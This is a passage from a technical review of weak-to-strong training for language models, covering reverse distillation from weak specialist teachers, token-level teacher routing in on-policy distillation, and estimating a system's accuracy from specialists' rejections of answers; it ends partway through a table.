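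Park and colleagues derive two properties from the formula. The new gradient is zero only when the old one is zero, so the teacher cannot move the student where the verifier gives no reason to move. And the new gradient makes at least as much progress as the old one for a sufficiently small step:

g_t · g̃_t = ‖g_t‖² + λ·u_t² ≥ ‖g_t‖²

In the example, the left side is 0.54 and ‖g_t‖² is 0.38. These properties hold for the logits at each token, but Park and colleagues note that they may not hold for the network's parameters. All tokens share those parameters, so enlarging some gradients can change the outcome when gradients from different tokens conflict.

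If the teacher's training had instead lowered A and raised B, d_t and u_t would both change sign, so their product and the new gradient would stay the same. At this token, a teacher that had learned exactly the wrong preference would therefore be as useful as one that had learned the right one, because the teacher supplies only the line along which to speed up, and the verifier determines the direction.

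The sign matters only early in training. The method at first enlarges only gradients that agree with the teacher's direction, then gradually includes opposing ones, over the first 75 updates in the puzzle experiments below. Early on, the student's correct answers still contain many unhelpful tokens, so disagreement with the teacher is often a mistake. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when Park and colleagues enlarged only opposing gradients. Enlarging only agreeing gradients raised accuracy quickly, but the answers then grew toward the maximum length and accuracy declined.

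The teacher's direction can also contain side effects of its training. On a puzzle called Color Cube, the teacher had learned to write much shorter answers. The student learned this too, and its accuracy stalled at 52.5%. When Park and colleagues measured the teacher's change from a later starting point, after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5%.

### Four puzzle specialists and one student

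The main test with several teachers used four kinds of puzzles. In Knights & Knaves, the solver works out who is lying. In Quantum Lock, the solver finds a sequence of moves that reaches a target, and a valid sequence that is not the expected length gets half marks. In String Manipulation, the solver changes text according to rules, and in Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target.

Each specialist was a Qwen3-4B-Base model with 4 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on one kind of puzzle. The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, which has twice as many parameters. Each batch contained the four kinds of puzzle in equal proportion, and a task label matched each puzzle to its specialist. Training lasted 300 updates.

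Park and colleagues compared four ways of training the student. Mix-RL uses only the verifier, and multi-teacher distillation uses only the specialists' probabilities. KDRL uses both and gradually reduces the weight on the specialists to zero. The fourth, on-policy reverse distillation (OPRD), is the new method. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Knights & Knaves | Quantum Lock | String Manipulation | Countdown | Average |
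|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 57.50 | 46.58 | 32.00 | 42.50 | 44.65 |
| Student before training | 11.00 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.04 |
| Mix-RL | 64.90 | 43.91 | 35.90 | 46.00 | 47.68 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 57.10 | 37.70 | 35.50 | 42.10 | 43.10 |
| KDRL | 65.90 | 44.09 | 35.00 | 44.90 | 47.47 |
| OPRD | 80.70 | 59.68 | 39.70 | 55.00 | 58.77 |

OPRD scored highest on all four puzzles. It averaged 14.1 points more than the specialists and 11.1 more than Mix-RL. Its lead over Mix-RL was almost 16 points on Knights & Knaves and Quantum Lock, but less than 4 on String Manipulation.

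The trained students' scores are averages over five checkpoints, taken every 60 updates, so they depend on learning speed as well as the final result. For example, a student that scores 60% at every checkpoint averages 60%, while one that scores 20%, 35%, 50%, 58% and 60% averages 44.6%. Part of OPRD's lead therefore comes from learning faster. It needed 55% fewer updates than Mix-RL to reach the specialists' level, although it also kept improving afterwards.

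PGR makes little sense here for the same reason. The closest equivalent to a ceiling is Mix-RL, which would give OPRD a PGR of 14.1 / 3.0, or about 470%, but after 300 updates Mix-RL was probably still well short of the student's real limit.

Each test used 200 puzzles of each kind, so the standard error of the average at any one checkpoint is somewhat under 2 points. OPRD's lead is much larger than that. But because of the cost, Park and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

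### What the specialists contribute

Multi-teacher distillation is the only method in the table that trains the student without a verifier. The student's average score was 1.6 points below the specialists', although the early checkpoints lower its average. The student beat its specialist on String Manipulation but scored almost 9 points below it on Quantum Lock, which Park and colleagues see as a sign of interference between the tasks. Even with perfect routing, training the student to match these weak specialists did not make it better than them on average.

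Even without a verifier, a weak teacher may be able to do somewhat better. Park and colleagues also tested W2S-OPD, which builds a target from the student's original probabilities. It multiplies each token's probability by the factor by which training changed the teacher's probability for that token, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The teachers averaged 44.0 over one math test and two of the puzzles, with a separate teacher and student for each. Students trained to match their teachers averaged 45.7, and those trained with W2S-OPD averaged 49.2. OPRD reached 60.8, so the verifier seems to matter more than how the method uses the teacher's change.

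OPRD assumes that a program, the verifier, can recognize correct answers, so it does not solve the original weak-to-strong problem. Without such a program, a reward model could take its place, but OPRD would then also enlarge updates based on the reward model's errors. Even with a perfect verifier, the student has to succeed sometimes. In a test with a much smaller student, most answers were invalid, and the verifier gave little to learn from. All three methods that relied on the verifier stayed below 20% on Knights & Knaves, while plain distillation reached 40.5%.

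None of the runs used a single 4-billion-parameter generalist, trained on all four puzzles, as the teacher. The results therefore show that weak teachers can speed up reinforcement learning, but not that the teachers should be specialists. A generalist's change during training might give an equally good direction, and using one teacher would make routing unnecessary. The comparison is worth making because *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that a student taught by several specialists did not beat one taught by the best single specialist.

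Park and colleagues also trained separate students on the four puzzles, each with a single specialist. With OPRD, those students averaged 55.18, compared with 58.77 for the shared student with four teachers. The difference can't be credited to the additional teachers, because the training also differed. Each separate student trained for 150 updates on one kind of puzzle, and its score averages checkpoints taken every 30 updates. The shared student trained for 300 updates, but each kind of puzzle made up only a quarter of each batch, so by the end it had seen half as many puzzles of each kind.

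The shared student's higher score may still mean that training on one kind of puzzle helps with the others, perhaps because they all require the final answer in the same format. Mix-RL, which uses no teachers, also averaged more than separate reinforcement learning (47.68 against 41.81). Such a benefit would differ from the independence that Zhou and colleagues found, but a fair test would need to equalize the number of updates or the number of puzzles of each kind.

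The comparison with Mix-RL also leaves out the compute used to train the specialists. Three of them are checkpoints from update 105 of their own reinforcement learning and the fourth is from update 75, which makes 390 updates in total. If an update takes half as much compute for a model half the size, this equals about 195 updates of the student. Mix-RL could then have trained for about 495 updates instead of 300 with the same total compute. Using specialists takes less additional compute if they already exist, and less per student if several students can use them.

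The four kinds of puzzles are also easy to tell apart, and the task labels always identify the right specialist. Ordinary requests to a chatbot may fit several domains or none. OPRD might tolerate routing mistakes better than plain distillation, though Park and colleagues did not test this. Under OPRD, a wrong specialist would only enlarge a less useful part of the student's own gradient, while under plain distillation it would become the student's target.

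## Routing between specialist teachers in on-policy distillation

Routing is harder without the reliable task labels that Park and colleagues used. Three experiments show how specialists can share the teaching in on-policy distillation, but none uses weak teachers to train a stronger student.

*MOPD-Router* (2026) used three specialists with 4 billion parameters to teach students with 1.7 or 4 billion. The students averaged 27% and 36% on nine tests before training, while the specialists averaged 52% on the tests in their own fields. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* used teachers and students with 1.5 billion parameters in its main experiments. Both teachers were about twice as good at math as the student, but one was worse at science. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a student and its teachers from the same version of Tencent's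 Hunyuan3 model. These experiments can therefore show how well a student combines what specialists know, but not directly how far a strong student can surpass weak specialists.

### A weight for every teacher at every token

The usual method, fixed routing, sends the student's whole answer to the teacher for the prompt's domain. MOPD-Router has every teacher score every token and then weights the scores. Let s_t be the prompt together with the answer up to token t, and let y_t be the token that the student wrote next. If π_i and π_S are the probabilities from teacher i and from the student, the teacher's score is

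A_i,t = log π_i(y_t | s_t) − log π_S(y_t | s_t)

The score is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did. The combined score is

A_t = Σ over i of w_i,t · A_i,t

Training makes tokens with positive combined scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Under fixed routing, the weight w at every token is 1 for the domain's teacher and 0 for the others.

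The researchers tried several rules for setting the weights. The best one, ExpertAlign, compares each teacher with the student and also with the base model from which all three teachers started their specialist training. For the 16 tokens that the student considers most likely, it calculates two lists of numbers:

e_i = log π_i − log π_base and d_i = log π_i − log π_S

The first list is what the teacher learned in its specialist training, and the second is what it would change in the student. A teacher's weight is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Teachers with a negative cosine get no weight. The method rescales the other weights to add up to 1, and it skips the token if no teacher has a positive cosine.

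Neither the weights nor the scores require correct answers, but the teachers learned their skills through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so their earlier training did use correct answers. The rule also needs the base model and each teacher's probabilities, which rules out human teachers.

A little algebra shows which teachers the rule drops. Let r be how far the student has moved from the base model in the direction of e_i, as a fraction of how far the teacher moved. Then

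e_i · d_i = ‖e_i‖² · (1 − r)

If the student has gone 40% as far as the teacher, r is 0.4 and the teacher keeps some weight, but at 120% the product is negative and the teacher gets no weight. In that case, ordinary distillation would pull the student back toward the teacher, which would matter even more with weak teachers.

The 4-billion-parameter student started as the base model, so at the first step e_i and d_i are identical, every cosine is 1, and the three teachers get equal weights whatever the prompt. The weights can differ only once training has changed the student. The cosine also ignores the size of the change, so a teacher that hardly changed in its specialist training can get as much weight as one that changed a lot.

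### How much weight goes to other fields

The routing mass of a teacher in a domain is its share of all the weight on answers to that domain's prompts:

R_d,i = (sum of w_i,t over all tokens in domain d) / (sum of all teachers' weights over the same tokens)

For each of the math, code and instruction-following prompt sets, more than half of the routing mass went to the two teachers from other domains, though equal weights would give them two-thirds. All three teachers passed the cosine test at 37% to 51% of tokens, depending on the student and the training data.

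In one example, the teachers' weights followed the content of the answer. The smaller student was asked to sum the integers from 1 to 100, check the result in Python, and give the final answer in JSON. Fixed routing would have to assign the whole answer to one specialist. The student found 5050 with the formula n(n + 1)/2, wrote a short program, and put the result into JSON. The math teacher's weight peaked during the calculation, the code teacher's rose during the Python check, and the instruction-following teacher's rose around the JSON.

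But the program only re-evaluated the same formula, so it could not have caught a mistake in the formula. The weights followed the kind of text the student was writing, which does not mean that the highest-weighted teacher improved that text. This was also a single example, which the researchers divided into stages by hand.

The test scores are better evidence. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over nine tests. "Balanced routing", from *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026), also uses domain labels but adjusts how much each domain counts in training.

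| Training data | Student | Equal weights | Fixed routing | Balanced routing | ExpertAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled by domain | 1.7B | 35.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Labeled by domain | 4B | 48.2 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| Unlabeled | 1.7B | 34.5 | 36.3 | 34.0 | 38.6 |
| Unlabeled | 4B | 47.9 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 53.8 |

ExpertAlign beat fixed routing by 2.3 to 5.0 points. In three repeat runs with labeled data and the larger student, its lead averaged 3.8 points and varied little. Its lead over balanced routing was smaller on labeled data, and was within the margin of error for the smaller student.

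With labeled data, the larger student also scored higher than the math specialist in math (47.0% against 43.5%) and the code specialist in code (64.2% against 60.3%), but stayed slightly behind the instruction-following specialist in following instructions. A student can therefore learn from teachers of its own size and become better than any of them, even without correct answers during distillation.

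Fixed and balanced routing need domain labels, so another language model labeled the prompts in the unlabeled data. Half of this data was math problems whose solutions use code, and the labeling model assigned only 3.3% of all prompts to the code teacher. When five people checked a sample, their majority vote agreed with 99% of the math labels but only 76% of the code labels. Part of ExpertAlign's lead here may come from single labels fitting mixed tasks poorly.

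### Which part of the routing helps?

Two further tests on the labeled data separate the benefit of additional teachers from that of finer weights.

| Training method | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed routing | 37.5 | 50.6 |
| ExpertAlign with the domain's teacher only | 37.8 | 51.8 |
| All teachers, same weights throughout an answer | 36.6 | 52.6 |
| All teachers, new weights at each token | 40.2 | 54.6 |

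Adding the other teachers to ExpertAlign raised accuracy by about 2.5 points for both students. Keeping the weights the same throughout an answer lowered the smaller student's accuracy by 3.6 points, leaving it less accurate than with fixed routing. The larger student lost 2.0 points but still did slightly better than with only the domain's teacher. Teachers from other fields therefore helped both students most when their weights could change from token to token, and helped the smaller student only then. Weighting teachers per example in RAVEN brought no such gain on images, but its teachers were nearly interchangeable.

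Dropping teachers helped more than adjusting the weights of those that remained. On labeled data, giving equal weight to only the teachers that passed the cosine test improved on weighting all teachers equally by 2.8 and 4.8 points. Using the cosines as weights added another 1.6 or 1.7 points.

The researchers chose to compare 16 tokens after looking at the larger student's test scores, which could make the method look slightly better than it is. Results were similar with 1 to 16 tokens but worse with 32. Very unlikely tokens can dominate the comparison because it uses ratios of probabilities. A drop from 0.001 to 0.000001 changes the natural logarithm by 6.9, while a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 changes it by 0.22.

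Confidence was a poor way to choose among teachers. The math teacher was the most confident of the three at about 70% of tokens and the code teacher at only 9%, so the weights mostly reflected how confident each teacher generally was. Adjusting for this only raised the smaller student's average on unlabeled data from 34.7% to 34.8%, about the same as with equal weights.

Another rule gave more weight to teachers that disagreed with the student, as long as both gave high probability to many of the same tokens. It beat fixed routing by 0.4 and 1.5 points on unlabeled data. RAVEN and co-supervised learning do the opposite and trust the teachers that agree with the student. But disagreement doesn't mean the teacher is better. In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026), the student had caught up with its math teacher's estimated ability at 170 of 200 recorded steps, yet their token probabilities still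 differed.

*Compatibility Matters* (2026) proposes another rule, which chooses a teacher for each token by how closely the teacher's internal representations match the student's. It also points out that the best token-level scheme can't be worse than fixed routing, since fixed routing is itself one of the possible schemes. This doesn't help find the best scheme, and other schemes can do worse than fixed routing, as equal weights did in all four comparisons.

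### Why a domain label does not confine a teacher

Fixed routing assumes that a math teacher affects mainly the student's math. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* tested this with two teachers that came from the same model as the student. JustRL was trained with reinforcement learning on math, and Nemotron with reinforcement learning on several subjects. JustRL was better at math, while Nemotron was much better at science and following instructions.

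In the first arrangement, JustRL taught on math prompts and Nemotron on science and instruction-following prompts. The researchers then changed each teacher's share of the prompts without changing the total. As JustRL's share rose from 1/2 to 25/27, the student's scores in science, programming and instruction following fell toward JustRL's lower scores. Early in training, the student's science accuracy dropped by about 5% even though JustRL taught only on math prompts.

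Giving JustRL a larger share of the prompts also meant using fewer science prompts, which could itself explain that result. The researchers therefore swapped the roles, so that Nemotron taught math and JustRL taught science and instruction following. Giving Nemotron more of the prompts raised the student's scores in science and instruction following, although fewer prompts came from those fields. The scores depended more on which teacher handled most of the prompts than on the subjects of the prompts.

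The math results are less even. The table shows the student's average accuracy on five sets of math problems, where it started at 8.8%.

| JustRL's share of prompts | JustRL teaches math | JustRL teaches science and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.3% | 17.5% |
| 76% | 19.6% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 19.1% | 15.8% |
| 24% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| 7% | 17.4% | not tested |
| 0% | 14.9% | 15.8% |

The first score in the table is doubtful, because it and the five scores it is based on are identical to JustRL's own. In the middle column, accuracy hardly changed until JustRL's share fell below a quarter. In the last column, a student that JustRL, the better math teacher, taught only on science and instruction-following prompts reached 17.5% in math, while one that Nemotron taught only on math prompts reached 15.8%.

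In another run, the two teachers took turns. Nemotron first taught on science prompts, and the student's science scores rose sharply. JustRL then taught on math prompts, and the science scores fell back toward their original level, even though JustRL never scored an answer to a science question.

The likely reason is that on-policy distillation changes how the student reasons in general. A math answer contains many steps that are not specific to math, such as breaking down a problem or checking an earlier result. Matching the teacher on these steps changes parameters that the student also uses for science. Training on math problems that the teacher never solved also improved the student about as much as training on problems it always solved, so the student must have learned something other than the answers.

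When teacher and student came from the same model, training on one subject also brought the student close to the teacher's level in others, whereas with different models most of the improvement stayed in the subject of the prompts. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter student, giving the math teacher more prompts lowered math accuracy. That teacher came from a different model than the student, while the science teacher came from the same model as the student and was also good at math.

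Zhou and colleagues had found that weakening or removing one teacher had almost no effect on the other skills. Their student copied finished answers to short tasks, whereas these students learned from scores on their own long chains of reasoning. The numbers of skills and teachers also differed, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

Token-level weights would not necessarily prevent interference. ExpertAlign tests whether a teacher's correction matches what the teacher learned, but not whether what the teacher learned was good. For example, JustRL was worse at science than the model it came from. If a student started from that same model, JustRL's corrections would at first have a cosine of 1, including those that make the student worse at science.

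### Interference or too little training?

A shared student can also fall short because some domains get too little training. Gao and colleagues trained math, code and instruction-following specialists from one 3-billion-parameter model, then distilled the specialists into another copy of that model. Every prompt had the correct domain label. The last column shows how much of the difference between the starting model and the specialists each method recovered.

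| Model | Average score | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.67 | 0% |
| One student, fixed routing | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 28.96 | 49.3% |
| Specialists' parameter changes added together | 30.46 | 71.7% |
| One student, balanced routing | 31.24 | 83.4% |
| Three students, one per specialist | 31.55 | 88.0% |
| Three specialists | 32.35 | 100% |

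Even with perfect routing by domain, the shared student recovered only about a third of the difference. Merging the specialists' parameters, which needs no distillation, recovered twice as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to unequal amounts of training signal and found little sign that disagreement between the teachers was the main cause. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total but supplied only 0.99% of the tokens the student learned from, because their answers were short.

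Balanced routing weights the domains so that long answers don't outweigh short ones, shifts training toward the domains where the student is furthest behind its teacher, and updates the student's probabilities before each training step. Together, these three changes recovered most of what fixed routing had lost.

Unequal training can explain why a skill improves too little, but not why the math-trained teacher pushed science below its starting level. Both problems are probably real. The right correction also varies between experiments. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, instruction-following feedback was several times more spread out than math feedback and dominated the student's updates, so reducing its influence helped. Gao and colleagues had to increase the influence of instruction-following feedback. A developer therefore has to measure how much each domain affects the student instead of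 assuming that equal numbers of prompts balance the domains.

*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) has the other specialists also score the answers that the domain's teacher scores. The method uses their agreement to decide how much each token should count, and their scores to limit updates that could damage other skills.

### Four specialists against one general teacher

None of these comparisons includes a generalist that learned all the domains. Chen and colleagues tested such a generalist while training a search agent, a model that looks up information before it answers. Reinforcement learning on search tasks had made their model better at searching but worse at most other tasks. They continued the search training and added distillation from four specialists in math, code, logical reasoning and science. Domain labels determined which specialist scored each answer.

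For comparison, Chen and colleagues replaced the four specialists with one general teacher trained across all the domains. They give no further details of its training. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent on all 18 tests. The last column is for specialists trained without their usual curriculum, which starts with problems of medium difficulty and then adds easier and harder ones.

| Field | Test | General teacher | Four specialists | Specialists without curriculum |
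|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | HYEval3.1 | 17.94 | 19.58 | 18.83 |
| Code | AutoCodeBench v2 | 69.94 | 74.15 | 71.84 |
| Math | HYEval3.1 | 16.85 | 18.46 | 16.94 |
| Math | AMO Bench | 12.62 | 16.12 | 15.25 |
| Math | AMO Bench, Chinese | 14.37 | 24.00 | 18.67 |
| Math | IMO AnswerBench | 48.56 | 49.81 | 49.10 |
| Math | IMO AnswerBench, Chinese | 45.12 | 53.87 | 49.02 |
| Math | Math-T v2 | 11.73 | 13.41 | 11.90 |
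| Math | AIME25 | 70.00 | 66.33 | 66.33 |
| Math | Minerva Math | 50.74 | 52.94 | 53.49 |
| Science | HYEval3.1 | 33.30 | 37.83 | 34.31 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 75.51 | 76.64 | 76.64 |
| Science | Frontier Science Olympiad | 48.00 | 50.00 | 46.75 |
| Science | SUPERChem-v3 | 23.00 | 22.60 | 23.20 |
| Logic | HYEval3.1 | 40.35 | 46.90 | 36.64 |
| Logic | PRBench Legal Hard | 29.31 | 32.79 | 28.71 |
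| Logic | PRBench Finance Hard | 28.19 | 33.42 | 28.41 |
| Logic | BBEH Mini | 39.60 | 47.86 | 40.65 |
| All | Average | 37.5 | 40.9 | 38.1 |

The student with four specialists did better on 16 of the 18 tests, by 3.4 points on average. Its lead was largest in logical reasoning, where, for example, it scored 46.90% against 40.35% on HYEval3.1. The general teacher did better on AIME25 and SUPERChem-v3, but neither exception means much, since the first has only 30 problems and the difference on the second was 0.4 points.

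Without the curriculum (last column), the specialists' average lead over the general teacher shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.6, and they do worse than the general teacher on the HYEval3.1 logic test. Chen and colleagues describe the curriculum only for the specialists, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from specialization. If the general teacher was also trained with a curriculum, specialization could account for all 3.4 points. If it wasn't, about 2.8 of those points could come from the curriculum.

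The general teacher and the specialists may also have differed in training compute. Chen and colleagues don't report how long the general teacher trained or whether its training matched that of all four specialists combined. If every teacher trained for the same number of steps, the specialists together used about four times as much compute as the general teacher. The number of teachers is a smaller concern than in RAVEN, because only one teacher scores each answer here, so the teachers' errors can't average out.

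### When finer routing is worth its cost

Fixed routing seems sufficient when each prompt needs mainly one skill, the labels are reliable and every domain has enough influence on the student. Under those conditions, Gao and colleagues' balanced student scored within 0.3 points of three separate students. ExpertAlign beat balanced routing by 1.1 to 2.2 points on labeled data, but by more than 4 points on the mixed, unlabeled data. Finer routing therefore looks most useful for tasks that combine skills.

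Fixed routing also takes little compute to run with many teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. Each answer needs only one specialist, so the compute needed to score it does not grow with the number of specialists. The developers keep one specialist on the GPUs at a time and swap in others as needed.

ExpertAlign has to run every teacher and the base model on every answer. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to estimate the compute required. If all the models have N parameters, distillation from one teacher takes about 12N operations per token, including 2N for the teacher. By the same count, ExpertAlign takes 18N with three teachers and 36N with twelve. In the test with three teachers, measured training time per token rose by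 only 18%, probably because writing an answer takes much longer than scoring it.

Training the specialists usually takes far more compute than combining them. Liu and colleagues trained separate specialists by reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one student with fixed routing. Distillation added 5.2% to the compute used to train two specialists and 8.0% to that used to train four. For math and code, training the specialists and distilling them matched reinforcement learning on both domains together, with 42% less compute in total.

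Weak teachers may not offer that saving. The specialists in this test were further-trained copies of the student, and a smaller teacher can't normally be a copy of a larger student. Liu and colleagues found that distillation from other models was generally less efficient than reinforcement learning. If the findings about shared origin also hold for weak teachers, they would affect the student less outside the subjects they teach, but the student would also learn less from them.

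## Human specialists who can only rule answers out

ExpertAlign and similar routing rules compare the teachers' probabilities, which human experts can't supply. Narrow specialists often can't supply a full answer either. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using such judgments to measure and improve AI systems on questions that no single expert can answer.

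Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to the field of one specialist. The protocol has three steps:

1. Choose one of the K specialists at random.
2. Ask whether the correct answer is the one in that specialist's field.
3. Record a "yes" as an ordinary label, which gives the correct answer, and a "no" as a complementary label, which gives one answer that is wrong.

Suppose an illness could be a disease of the heart, the stomach, the nerves or the lungs. If the patient has an ulcer, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the question goes to the cardiologist, who rules out heart disease and leaves three possibilities. With K possible classes, specialists confirm an average of one in K and reject the rest. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017) had already suggested asking crowdworkers whether an item belongs to one random class, because that is quicker than picking the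 right class from a long list. Yin and colleagues use the same kind of question because no single expert can judge the whole list.

Bad routing does less harm here than in the earlier schemes, where the wrong specialist often gave a wrong label. A cardiologist who gets the ulcer case can correctly rule out heart disease, though that isn't very informative. This works only if specialists know where their field ends, which many jobs already require. Yin and colleagues give the example of engineers who can say that a software fault isn't on their side without knowing where it is. Experiments with networks that must always choose a class can't show this benefit, although a network could be given an extra output for "none of mine".

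### Estimating accuracy from rejections

Let A be the AI system's accuracy, and let q be the share of rejections in which the system's answer differs from the rejected one. When the system is right, it always avoids the rejected answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and a random rejection hits that one with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

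and rearranging gives the estimate

A = (K − 1)·q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The system chose the rejected answer 10% of the time, and a random rejection exposes a third of its mistakes, so its error rate must be about 30%. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018) had derived a more general version of this formula and suggested using it to compare models when no correct labels are available.

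The estimate is right on average, but it is noisy because each exposed mistake counts K − 1 times. With n rejections, its variance is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for n ordinary labels. Matching the precision of ordinary labels therefore takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections.

| Options | Accuracy of the AI system | Rejections needed per ordinary label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
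| 4 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 12.4 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 71 |

The protocol also produces some confirmations. Yin and colleagues estimate accuracy from each kind of label, then combine the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Suppose 1,000 questions with four options produce 250 confirmations and 750 rejections, and the true accuracy is 0.7. The standard error is 2.9 points for the confirmations and 3.3 points for the rejections, so the confirmations get a weight of 0.56 and the rejections 0.44. If the two estimates are 0.72 and 0.68, the combined estimate is about 0.70, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

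The true variances depend on A, so the weights have to be computed from the estimates. If a small sample has only a few confirmed questions and the system answers them all correctly, the estimated variance from those questions is zero and the rejections get no weight. Yin and colleagues also give a maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the accuracy that makes all the observed counts most probable. It avoids this problem and gives almost the same result in larger samples.

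### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues ran three sets of experiments without any real specialists. A program generated the confirmations and rejections from the answer keys, because collecting questions beyond human ability would have cost too much. The experiments can therefore show whether the calculations work, but not whether doctors or financial analysts reject answers reliably.

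The first set used four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), MedQA (American medical licensing exams), GPQA (difficult science questions), and MATH-MC (math problems). GPT-5-nano answered the first three, and GPT-4.1-nano answered the math problems, once directly and once with written reasoning. Each estimate used 300 ordinary labels, 300 rejections, or a combination of 300 ordinary labels and K − 1 times as many rejections, with 120 in place of 300 for GPQA. The table gives the estimated accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the typical standard error of one run in parentheses.

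| Benchmark | Options | Full answer key | Ordinary labels | Same number of rejections | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 (2.4) | 77.0 (8.0) | 78.0 (1.8) |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 (1.5) | 92.7 (2.7) | 91.9 (1.1) |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 (4.4) | 59.2 (9.4) | 65.1 (3.3) |
| MATH-MC, direct | 5 | 44.2 | 47.6 (2.9) | 48.4 (7.7) | 44.9 (2.4) |
| MATH-MC, with reasoning | 5 | 83.9 | 84.9 (2.1) | 80.4 (5.0) | 83.9 (1.6) |

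As the theory predicts, the standard errors are 1.8 to 3.3 times as large for rejections as for the same number of ordinary labels, and adding the rejections to the ordinary labels reduces the standard errors by about a fifth to a quarter. The combined estimate was closest to the full answer key on average, though on GPQA it was 5.6 points too high. But these benchmarks don't involve a division of labor, because the answer options in a multiple-choice question don't correspond to different specialties.

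The second set came closer to the intended use. In EDINET-Bench, an AI system reads a Japanese financial report and identifies the company's industry from 16 options, each of which could have its own analyst. In Medical Abstracts, it assigns a medical paper's abstract to a disease category. Yin and colleagues knew of no public medical benchmark whose classes match medical specialties exactly, so the disease categories stand in for specialties.

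| Data | Ordinary labels | Rejections | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDINET-Bench, 496 reports | 19.4 (7.1) | 10.8 (16.5) | 18.0 (6.5) |
| EDINET-Bench, 3,269 reports | 21.7 (2.9) | 26.6 (5.9) | 22.6 (2.6) |
| Medical Abstracts | 70.4 (1.0) | 68.8 (1.1) | 69.7 (0.7) |

Adding the rejections improved precision on the medical data as much as about 75% more ordinary labels would have, compared with about 25% more on the larger financial set. With 16 industries and an accuracy near 20%, 15 rejections for every confirmation add little.

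### Choosing among agent designs

The third set used rejections to improve an AI system. An agent design, or workflow, specifies how a language model should work through a task, for example by drafting several answers and then choosing one. The programs ADAS and AFlow search for good designs automatically. A language model proposes a design, the program scores it on validation questions, and the scores guide later proposals. Yin and colleagues replaced the usual accuracy score with one calculated from simulated rejections, trying both q itself and the accuracy estimate.

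The table shows the accuracy of the selected designs on separate test questions, in percent.

| Test | ADAS, q | ADAS, estimate | AFlow, q | AFlow, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| MATH-MC | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical Abstracts | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

Yin and colleagues report that both programs beat seven designs written by people when the better of the two scores is used for each test. They didn't compare this with a search guided by correct answers, so we can't tell how much the weaker labels hurt performance. Taking the better of two results also makes the method look slightly better than it is.

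The differences between the two scores are puzzling because the accuracy estimate rises linearly with q, so both scores always rank a given set of designs in the same order. Yin and colleagues attribute the differences to the estimate's higher variance, but the formula magnifies the real differences between designs by the same factor as the noise. The size of the scores could still affect which designs the search tries next. Chance could also explain the differences, since the searches had only 88 validation questions for GPQA and 120 for each of the other tests. With one rejection per GPQA question, the standard error of a single design's estimated accuracy would be about 12 points.

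The best designs for the medical task had several stages. ADAS found one that lists the medical principles in an abstract, then uses them to classify the abstract. AFlow found one that writes a review, generates several answers and selects the most consistent one. Yin and colleagues see this as evidence that rejections encourage structured reasoning, but both programs might have found similar designs with ordinary labels.

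None of these searches changed the language model's parameters. The experiments show that rejections can help choose how to use a model, but they don't show that rejections can train a strong student, so the experiments have no equivalent of PGR.

### Missing owners and wrong rejections

The formula assumes that every possible answer has a specialist who can reject it. If nobody covers lung disease, a system that wrongly answers "lung disease" will not be caught. The correct answer may also be missing from the list. With four options, all the specialists will then reject their own options, and the system's answer will differ from a randomly chosen rejected option 75% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy of 25% on these questions, although every answer is wrong. An illness that belongs to two fields causes a different problem, because two specialists can correctly say yes.

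If every answer has a reliable owner, asking all the specialists will always identify the correct answer, even when no single specialist could. The protocol can save the specialists' time on such questions, but it doesn't extend supervision to questions that the group couldn't answer.

Specialists also have to reject reliably. Suppose the system is 70% accurate on 4,000 four-option questions, and specialists wrongly reject 5% of the correct answers they see. The right specialist gets 1,000 questions and wrongly rejects 50. If these mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the counts are as follows.

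| | Rejections | System avoided the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rejections | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| Wrong rejections | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 3,050 | 2,715 |

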